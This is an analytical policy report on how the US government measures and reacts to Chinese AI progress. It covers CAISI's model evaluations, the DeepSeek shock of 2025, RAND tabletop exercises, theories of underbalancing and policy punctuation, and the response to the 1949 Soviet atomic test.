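The choice of tests affects the estimate far more than the statistical margin of error does. The American frontier rose by about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out no more than about nine months apart, so it gained at least 50 points a month on average. At that rate, an error of 28 points equals about half a month of progress, while switching from CAISI's benchmarks to DeepSeek's changes the estimate by six months.

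### How long a report takes

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek R1 eight months after its release. The later ones came much faster.

| Model | Released | Report published | Delay | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days | Shortcomings and security risks in DeepSeek's models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones |
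| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Uncertain | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | Level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Well behind the best American models at hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days | Strong hacking ability for an open-weight model |

The fall in the delay from 253 days to seven exaggerates the improvement. R1 came out before CAISI existed under that name and before it had instructions under the Action Plan to study Chinese models. The September 2025 report also covered DeepSeek V3.1, which came out only in August. By December, when CAISI (2025) reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, the delay was already down to about a month.

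Testing Kimi K3 took a week because UK AISI and CAISI did much less. They tested only hacking, and ran only some of those tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their overall hacking score on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks involve turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Choosing speed over broader testing was probably right for defenders who had days to prepare, but the report gave no overall lag in months, which a government planning its research budget would want.

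The delay then went back up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, dates CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 to 17 September, 34 days after the model's release. Z.ai published the weights some time after launching the model, which may have delayed the testers. A month therefore seems to be normal, though a week is possible when the question is narrow.

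Testing may not account for all of the 31 days. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, but NIST (2026) put it online nine days later, on 17 July. It gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it that day.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Judging by Kimi K3, three days would allow a narrow test at best. Since the later steps of a response take months or years, publishing in three days instead of a week would help network defenders and hardly anyone else.

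### Is the lag really eight months?

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off the sharpest argument about these estimates. Policymakers had taken comfort in believing that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after the release. Kimi K3 went straight to the top tier of Arena's public rankings and beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's front-end coding tests. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months, as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

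The usual reply is that the public tests overstate Kimi K3's ability. Clark noticed that the model was brittle, which suggested Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks at some cost to its general ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. The official result is consistent with that reply but doesn't settle the argument, because Fedasiuk's claim was about AI in general and the governments had tested only hacking, where Kimi K3 may be particularly weak.

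The lag varies by area. CAISI's comparison put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall, level with GPT-5.2, but only about four months behind in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The simple form of item response theory that CAISI uses assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. CAISI says it chose this form because it is simple and predicts results well, and it estimates hacking ability separately. Still, a single figure such as "eight months" doesn't show whether a model is slightly behind everywhere or level in mathematics but far behind in attacking networks.

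CAISI put the gap at eight months in May and six in July, but it changed its tests in between, so the drop is weak evidence that the gap narrowed. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no scores for ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and dropping such a test could make Chinese models look closer. Better evidence comes from UK AISI, which put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But comparing open models with closed ones isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States.

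Test conditions can also make a rival look weaker than it is. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI limits how much text each model may process per task, and holds that limit and the surrounding software constant across models. This makes the comparison fair, but a determined user could let a model process more text and get better results. CAISI can also answer suspicions of bias by pointing out that it publishes its formula and that most of its tests come from outside. But PortBench has to stay secret to be useful, so outsiders cannot verify its scores.

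The lag also leaves out price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. A slightly older model that a rival can afford to use widely may matter more than a better one it has to ration.

A month of lag also means a larger difference in capability when progress speeds up. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which he puts fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but he adds that "the months are denser now". A government that tracked only months could see the gap shrinking while the difference in what the models can do stayed the same or grew. For most decisions, the odds in each area would be a better guide.

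By late 2026, published estimates of the lag still varied widely. Khanna's August letter put it at three to six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Four to nine months seems the most defensible estimate, with the lower end more likely for hacking.

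### Where the findings go

CAISI posts its reports on a public website, so no single recipient has to respond. Budd's letter describes AI developers and businesses using the reports to avoid unsafe Chinese products. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement, so some purchasing decisions may depend on CAISI's tests. A group of federal agencies called TRAINS also tests models for national-security purposes, but it has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use.

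No public rule ties a test result to a larger decision. A finding that the lag had fallen below six months, for instance, would not automatically trigger a budget request, a review of chip controls or a meeting. In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration what public process and standards it used to make decisions about frontier models. In their letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they requested an unclassified answer within 30 days and called for a "durable, and technically grounded framework". The June executive order provides for one threshold, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but that threshold is part of the classified process for measuring hacking ability.

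The intelligence agencies' main public report on foreign threats is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress. A yearly survey of the whole world can give strategic warning that China is catching up in AI, but individual models come out too quickly for it to track. Z.ai and Moonshot, for example, released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within two months.

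A shorter route to the president may be opening. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads a new task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Counting from the announcement, the report would be due in early February 2027. Clayton has access to both the intelligence and the president, which should speed up acceptance of warnings. But he will also be helping to run AI policy while judging how serious the threat is, and he might shade that judgment to suit the policy.

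### Staffing and politics

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns four days into the job, and Khanna writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility to his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still in the role that November. Fall resigned in the same week as the Kimi K3 assessment, so the vacancy did not stop the testers from working quickly. It probably matters more after an assessment, when someone senior has to take an unwelcome result to the White House.

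CAISI is also short of money. A draft bill would authorise $100 million for it, ten times its present budget. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the bill had little chance of passing in that Congress, and a procedural rule blocked an attempt in June to add funds through another bill.

According to reports in June, the White House had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results. If so, the order did not stop all publication at first, because CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared later. CAISI had measured how closely Kimi K2 Thinking followed Communist Party talking points, but its later reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain nothing on censorship, the only subject it was told to study in the passage Khanna quotes.

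By November the Associated Press had reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research. The unit also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the unit's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. In early December, NIST's list of the unit's publications still showed GLM-5.3 as the latest Chinese model tested, although the unit had issued new draft guidance on other subjects.

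A classified finding can reach the White House as fast as a public one, but most of the members of Congress who would have to vote for any new spending would not see it. Without official results, they would have to judge the next Chinese model by its maker's claims and by public rankings, which in July made Kimi K3 look much closer to the frontier than the government's own tests did.

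## How officials react to an ambiguous report of an AI breakthrough

Congress faced an ambiguous report of this kind in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Senators had little to go on except the company's own figures and a sudden fall in share prices. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked in Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" John Cornyn, a Republican, had heard a suggestion that China might be lying.

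DeepSeek is the best-documented real case of officials facing an ambiguous report of an AI breakthrough. The other useful evidence comes from RAND exercises in which officials and analysts play the president's advisers in an invented AI crisis.

### The signs before January 2025

DeepSeek operated openly. Chinese media published glowing profiles of the company in 2023, the year it was founded, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. They described its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered model developers up to about $34 million a year towards computing costs, the largest such scheme in China. The private research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly tried its chatbot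 by autumn 2024.

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that they believed the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, described this at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The estimate was accurate, but OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to catch up first. British pandemic planners had made a similar mistake when they expected influenza.

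DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 along with a technical paper. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an outside analyst recalled reading the paper and writing about the company just after New Year. DeepSeek's app followed on 10 January and soon topped Apple's US App Store, according to *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025). R1, the reasoning model, came out on 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to office. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a White House adviser, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase used as the title of FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025).

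### A week between release and reaction

Investors took another week to react. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 18%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, one of the largest falls in history, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The same day Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the administration appeared as surprised as investors and that its first comments gave little idea of what it would do.

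The timing suggests that share prices did more than the model to get Washington's attention, since R1 had already been out for a week and V3 for about a month. The Cipher Brief's *China’s DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* reports that national security questions got less notice at first and came "to the fore" about a week after the business news.

| Date in 2025 | Days after R1's release | Government action |
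|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 7 | Trump comments on DeepSeek |
| 28 January | 8 | The White House says the National Security Council is reviewing it |
| 31 January | 11 | Texas bans it from state-owned devices |
| 8 April | 78 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing |
| 23 July | 184 | The administration publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 30 September | 253 | CAISI publishes its first evaluation |

Bans on DeepSeek came quickly and had an immediate effect. The US Navy told its personnel not to use it even before the market fell, and Texas was the first state to ban it. DeepSeek's app sent users' data to servers in China, which was reason enough to keep it off official devices however good the model was. Bans also need little new money, but they only protect data and do nothing about a rival's gains in AI.

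The proposals aimed at China's AI industry moved more slowly. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end American cooperation with China on AI, and Representative John Moolenaar called for stronger export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*. Congress did not pass Hawley's bill in 2025. The April hearing, "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", gathered expert advice, including *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (Fist, 2025), but could not change policy by itself.

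In June a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. This account was much more definite than the one the government had offered in January. The only early measure that might have slowed Chinese developers was an April restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, which the administration reversed in July. The Action Plan set out a general response to Chinese competition that same month, six months after R1, but most of it was still a list of tasks for agencies.

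### An intelligence failure or a policy failure?

The Cipher Brief's article on the "DeepSeek surprise" suggests a Type A failure. Senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and the article infers that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not warned policymakers about what DeepSeek had achieved or why it mattered. It blames the agencies' focus on traditional security threats and the bureaucratic hurdles analysts face before they can talk to American technology companies.

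This evidence is suggestive but not strong. An official who had ignored a warning would also have reason to claim to be surprised, and the reports that could settle the question are classified.

The Trump White House presented the episode as a Type B failure by its predecessor. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, said that the Biden administration "sat on its hands" while China developed the technology, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *White House 'Looking Into' National Security Implications of DeepSeek's AI*. Senator Ted Cruz also blamed Biden, but he thought Biden's AI policies had done too much and had "impeded" American leadership. Both had a political interest in blaming the previous administration.

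Biden's advisers had accepted the strategic warning. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would be central to competition with China. They put export controls on chips in place the following year. Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the team was laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office and that its successors would have to deal with.

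Officials seem to have had no specific warning that DeepSeek was about to match OpenAI's newest kind of model. On the public evidence, this was mostly a Type A failure, and the weak step was assessment. People in the Pentagon had found the chatbot, but apparently nobody told senior officials how much it mattered.

The change of government made matters worse. Even an excellent report on V3 in December would have reached a president with less than a month left in office, and Trump's team would have had to find it among everything else it was inheriting. But after 27 January every senior official knew about DeepSeek, so intelligence agencies are not to blame for the slow steps that followed. Those steps look more like Type B, although officials still didn't know what they had been warned about.

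### A breakthrough or a cheaper match?

Mok judged DeepSeek's R1 to be as good as OpenAI's o1, and its V3 as good as GPT-4o. Both American models were already available, so DeepSeek had matched existing abilities, and its only possible advance was in cost.

DeepSeek put its training cost at less than $6 million. As Meyer explains, this left out the research and experiments before the final training, so it was not comparable with what an American laboratory spends to develop a model. The number of chips was also in doubt. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the export controls of October 2022, and the US government did not restrict it until a year later, so DeepSeek could have bought them legally. But Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to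 at least 20,000 chips of the same generation, about ten times as many, and that half of them were H100s, which no one could legally have exported to China.

Those figures are compatible, because a company can own 20,000 chips and use a tenth of them for one training run, but they lead to different conclusions about how efficient DeepSeek was. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had copied information from their models, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside China's DeepSeek AI Miracle*.

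A host on the Just Security podcast asked Lauren Wagner whether DeepSeek's efficiency was genuine innovation or part of a predictable trend, and Wagner answered "a little bit of both". That is probably right, but a government choosing a response needs to know how much of each, because the two explanations call for different policies.

| Possible explanation | Response it would favour |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek found a much cheaper way to train models | More research at home, and less reliance on chip controls |
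| It bought good chips before the rules covered them | Quicker updates to the rules, then patience |
| It used smuggled chips | Better enforcement |
| It copied from American models | Tighter control over who can use those models |
| It exaggerated | Very little |

In the last week of January, many politicians picked an explanation that supported a policy they already favoured. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek had proved Trump right to repeal Biden's AI safety rules. Shalal, Shepardson and Singh reported in *Trump’s crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek’s shock rise* that Sacks also raised the possibility of intellectual property theft. Moolenaar wanted tighter export controls, while Senator Mike Rounds thought the country was already "on the right track". Their reaction differed from the disbelief that Betts described, because nearly everyone agreed that something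 important had happened.

More time would have resolved only some of the uncertainty. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so government testers could have answered Warner's question about its power in about a month, judging by the pace CAISI reached later that year. But tests of a finished model can't show what it cost, how many experiments failed or how the company got its chips. A government needs informants, financial records or shipping data to learn those things, and obtaining them may take months.

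The effect of the existing export controls was even harder to judge. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer that they had reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15% so far, and might need another year or two to have their full effect. DeepSeek's success in January was therefore not proof that the controls had failed. A government would have had to decide whether to keep them without knowing their full effect.

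### Two reports in two hours

RAND's "Day After AGI" tabletop exercises present participants with the same kind of problem. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counts 52 runs in about a year, across nine scenarios that include Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots. Two Moonshots is the closest to a rival's advance in AI, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it.

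The players act as the president's top security advisers. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. In the first of two turns, the players learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support. The players discuss courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs and make a recommendation to the president.

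*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's usual format, which is deliberately simple. Ten to 16 people play for two hours, without preparation, in a world set 12 to 18 months ahead but otherwise like the present. Players represent the interests of an office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

Neither claim in Two Moonshots is easy to check. An intelligence agency might confirm that the party has approved the money, but not that $200 billion and 12 months will be enough. In the second turn, the model is at least in the United States, but the company that controls access to it is also asking for help. The players therefore wanted the government to be able to assess frontier AI at home and abroad. They also wanted it to agree with AI companies, before a crisis, on how they would work together.

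Something similar to the second turn happened in September 2026. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. An adviser with two hours to brief the president could truthfully report either number. Even the higher one wouldn't settle whether Astra was AGI, because researchers disagree on what the term means.

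### What the players disagreed about

The definition of AGI affected how much time the players thought they had. Some definitions require only that an AI match humans at every intellectual task, while others emphasise how fast it could surpass them. The United States could respond over several years if a Chinese AGI would be only a very capable competitor, but a few months might be decisive if it would soon improve far beyond human ability.

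Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead. Those who expected one favoured more aggressive action, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's normal processes. They also gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

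The wish to bypass normal process follows fairly directly from the scenario. The Chinese programme is due to finish in 12 months, and the Pentagon's ordinary budget could not deliver new money by then, even if the president approved a response on the first day. Anyone who believes that the deadline is real and that coming second would be disastrous has to look for a faster route. The players often suggested private or public investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

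Officials also need less proof to act if they believe a lead in AI would last. Suppose, with invented figures, that acting on the report does 1 unit of harm whether or not the report is true, and that acting in time prevents 2 units of harm if it is true. Acting is then worthwhile only if the report is more likely true than false. If China would otherwise gain a permanent advantage, and acting prevents 20 units of harm, any chance above 5% is enough. A player who believes this will act on a report that is probably wrong, and will see little reason to wait for better tests. If an aggressive response could itself start a conflict, acting on a false report does more harm, so the report has to be more likely true to justify acting. Much of the argument in Two Moonshots was about how much harm acting would prevent and how much it could cause, and verifying the company's claim would not have ended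 it.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players don't know whether to blame China, terrorists or an AI system that has escaped human control. Smith and colleagues found in four runs that the best responses to these possibilities were incompatible. An attack by China might call for military mobilisation, while an escaped AI would call for rapid cooperation with China. As a partial solution, some players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems.

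The bans on DeepSeek were also no-regret measures, which probably helps explain their speed. This approach is sensible, but it favours small defensive steps. A government that took only no-regret measures would put off every large decision until the uncertainty had gone, which might never happen if AI improves gradually.

### What an exercise leaves out

Players in RAND's games can recommend emergency spending without asking Congress for the money. They can relax energy rules without facing lawsuits, and no voter will punish them if the Chinese programme turns out to be a bluff. Their recommendations therefore show what people might want to do without these limits, but are poor evidence of what a real government would do or how long it would take. Drawing on 26 later games about economic disruption, Sytsma (2026) concludes in *Infinite Potential* that AGI's effects could outpace every tool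 the government now has. A two-hour game is a good way to find out which tools people think are missing, but it doesn't show how long they would take to build.

The exercises also provide little evidence about whether officials would believe such a report. An expert briefs the players on each turn, and people who have agreed to spend two hours on an AGI crisis are unlikely to dismiss the intelligence report. A real report would arrive among dozens of others, perhaps from an agency that the president distrusts.

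The choice of players matters as well. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. Those groups were more realistic, though they too were playing cabinet members in an invented crisis.

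Designers influence a game's results through its scenario. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that facilitators of 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, another AI strategy game, saw races between the players become destabilising. This is consistent with the tensions in Two Moonshots, but a game about competition will naturally draw attention to the dangers of competing. Lawson (2026) makes a broader complaint in *The Day After 2*, arguing that when AI companies rehearse for the day after a disaster, journalists and officials come to treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because such serious people are worried about it. RAND rightly presents its exercises as preparation rather than prediction.

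Real officials with secret information can miss important possibilities too. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's National Security Advisor, held an exercise in the White House Situation Room on how an AI race with China might develop, including trade wars, armed conflict and the arrival of AGI. The results remain classified, but Sullivan has acknowledged that the exercise did not consider the United States rolling back its own export controls, according to The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*

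## How domestic politics delays or speeds the decision to act

A government can believe a warning and still not act, because its members disagree about what to do, who should pay and what they would lose politically. Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, attributes this kind of inaction to divisions within a country. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, who study public policy, put more emphasis on how hard it is to adopt any new policy.

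### Divided countries and unanswered threats

Structural realism, one of the main theories of international relations, predicts that a threatened state will build arms or find allies. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, pointed out that states often do neither. He used the term underbalancing for cases where a state has the means to answer a growing threat but fails to do so, or responds too weakly. Stangler (2012), in *Unanswered Threats*, a review of Schweller's 2006 book of the same name, quotes a stricter definition, which requires that the rival be "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" and that the state's own efforts be essential to deter or defeat it. Under this definition, a small country that leaves the work to a strong ally is not underbalancing.

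Schweller's book explains underbalancing by four conditions inside the country.

| Condition | What helps a state respond | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Leaders agree that there is a threat, how serious it is and what to do about it | Willingness to act |
| Elite cohesion | No lasting split by party, ideology, religion or government department keeps leaders from working together | Willingness to act |
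| Social cohesion | Citizens feel enough solidarity to make sacrifices for the country | Ability to raise money and troops |
| Government vulnerability | Leaders are secure enough to make demands on the public | Ability to raise money and troops |

Leaders can reach a consensus that a neighbour is dangerous but lack the cohesion to act on it. They may block a larger army because each faction fears that another would control it.

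Schweller's best-known case is Britain in the 1930s. According to Herrington's (2012) summary in *Review*, British leaders would not risk stability at home for greater security abroad. After the Great Depression, the public wanted money for social programmes and opposed more military spending. The government strengthened the air force and anti-aircraft defences against German bombers but avoided new alliances on the continent. Leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat but still could not agree on a policy. One faction wanted a more active form of appeasement, while Winston Churchill's faction wanted an alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

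France was more divided. Herrington reports 35 changes of prime minister under the Third Republic, plus 24 other changes of ministry. Some French leaders thought Hitler was only posturing. Others believed only the threat of war would stop him, and a third group agreed he was dangerous but was willing to let him take Eastern Europe to keep peace in the West. French policy became a mix of resistance, appeasement and attempts to leave the problem to allies.

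An earlier French case is probably better evidence, because it compares the same country in two periods. Between 1877 and 1898, republicans and opponents of the Catholic Church resisted military spending against Germany, partly because they feared that a stronger army would help the Church and the royalists regain power. After 1898 the Church and the royalists lost their influence, and France began to balance against Germany more effectively. But the French economy also started growing quickly, so greater unity was not the only change.

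### Objections to the theory

Stangler's main objection is that Schweller's theory relies on hindsight. Historians know that Hitler could not be appeased, but British ministers in 1935 did not, and Schweller admits that it is "often a very tricky business to infer intentions from behavior". His strict definition makes this worse, because nobody can be certain that a state is underbalancing until its rival has shown what it wants. This seriously limits the theory's use as a warning. The problem is greater for AI, where it is unclear whether a rival's better models make it an aggressor.

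Ripsman and Levy (2008) dispute the British case. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, they argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected a war. These leaders thought the military balance had shifted towards Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. In Ripsman and Levy's view, appeasement was mainly a way of putting off the war until then. If they are right, Britain had already decided on a response, and much of its delay came from the time it takes to build aircraft and train crews.

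Another objection, from Smith and Eslami, is that scholars of Schweller's school often assume that a state better able to raise resources will turn them directly into military power, when the connection is less straightforward. The theory's four conditions can also explain almost any failure, since nearly every country is divided about something. A fairer test would count how often divided countries still responded in time.

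I still think Schweller's distinction between agreeing on a threat and agreeing on a remedy is useful, even if his conclusion about Britain is wrong.

### Why policy stays still and then jumps

Even a united government can deal with only a few problems at once. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) base their account in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* on this limited attention. Officials ignore most of the information available about a problem, so they have a lot to catch up on when they finally turn to it. They then need the agreement of many people who can say no. In the United States, for example, a law normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president.

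*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) calls these obstacles institutional friction and illustrates them with Social Security, the American public pension system. Congress amended it heavily in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes before 1950. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised old-age and survivors' benefits by 77% and covered far more people.

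Their simplest model of a government's response is

R = βS − C

S is the strength of the signal that something needs to change, β is the benefit of acting on each unit of it, C is the cost of acting, and R is the resulting change in policy. While βS is smaller than C, policy doesn't change, so R is zero. Pressure builds up in the meantime, as it does between two plates of the earth's crust before an earthquake, and causes the later jump in policy.

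Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's progress adds one unit of pressure a month and that Congress passes a law only when the pressure reaches 12 units. Congress does nothing for a year and then responds to the whole year's progress at once. If the rival starts moving twice as fast, the law comes after six months, but by then the rival has gained as much as it would have in a year at the old speed. Congress can therefore respond sooner to a faster threat without acting at an earlier stage of the rival's progress.

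To test the idea, Jones and colleagues compared the sizes of changes in American elections, share prices, news coverage, lawmaking and budgets. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for an ordinary bell curve and higher when a set of changes combines many tiny ones with a few very large ones.

| Process | Kurtosis of changes |
|---|---|
| Elections to the House of Representatives | 3.7 |
| Dow Jones share index | 7.6 |
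| Presidential executive orders | 9.8 |
| New York Times stories on politics | 10.2 |
| Laws passed | 23.8 |
| House committee hearings | 29.3 |
| Budget authority (what Congress lets agencies commit to spend) | 85.3 |

The budget figure is adjusted for inflation and covers fiscal years 1947 to 2000. Most programmes changed very little in most years, and a few changes were huge. The broad pattern fits the theory, but hearings should have scored lower than laws, because it is much easier to hold a hearing than to pass a law. Jones and colleagues left out changes of more than 1,000%, but kurtosis is still very sensitive to a few extreme values. It also describes only the size of changes, so it can't show how long a problem went unaddressed or whether the eventual jump was the right size.

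The low figure for executive orders matters for a response to AI because export controls also come from the executive branch. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but a measure that needs few people's consent is also easy to undo. In July 2025, the administration reversed the restriction it had placed on Nvidia's H20 chip three months earlier.

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction also increases at later stages of policymaking outside the United States, in Belgium and Denmark. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) reports that budget increases are more punctuated than cuts in most of the systems it covers, and that differences between countries correspond to differences in their formal institutions.

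### The Soviet bomb, 1949 to 1950

The first Soviet atomic test is a good case for separating these delays because the evidence arrived quickly and most of the dates are known.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman dated 6 July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The test came about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second. Two later accounts give or imply expected dates that the memorandum does not support. American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* has experts predicting a bomb around 1952, and Langan Riekhof and Lin's figure of at least five years' surprise implies an expected date of 1954 or later.

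The CIA's estimates had become worse over time. Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the agency's analysts said in 1946 that a Soviet bomb was likely between 1950 and 1953, then leaned towards 1953. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. Yet a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Chemists could use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and only a nuclear programme could have needed so much of it. The analysts still trusted the surveys, and repeated the 1953 estimate five days before the Soviet test.

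Detection worked much better. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes an interim monitoring network that was running routinely by spring 1949.

| Date | Days after the test | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 1949 | 11 | The CIA's director reports abnormal radioactivity to Truman |
| 23 September 1949 | 25 | Truman announces the Soviet test |
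| 31 January 1950 | 155 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of strategy |
| 7 April 1950 | 221 | The review group finishes its report, NSC-68 |
| 25 June 1950 | 300 | North Korea invades South Korea |

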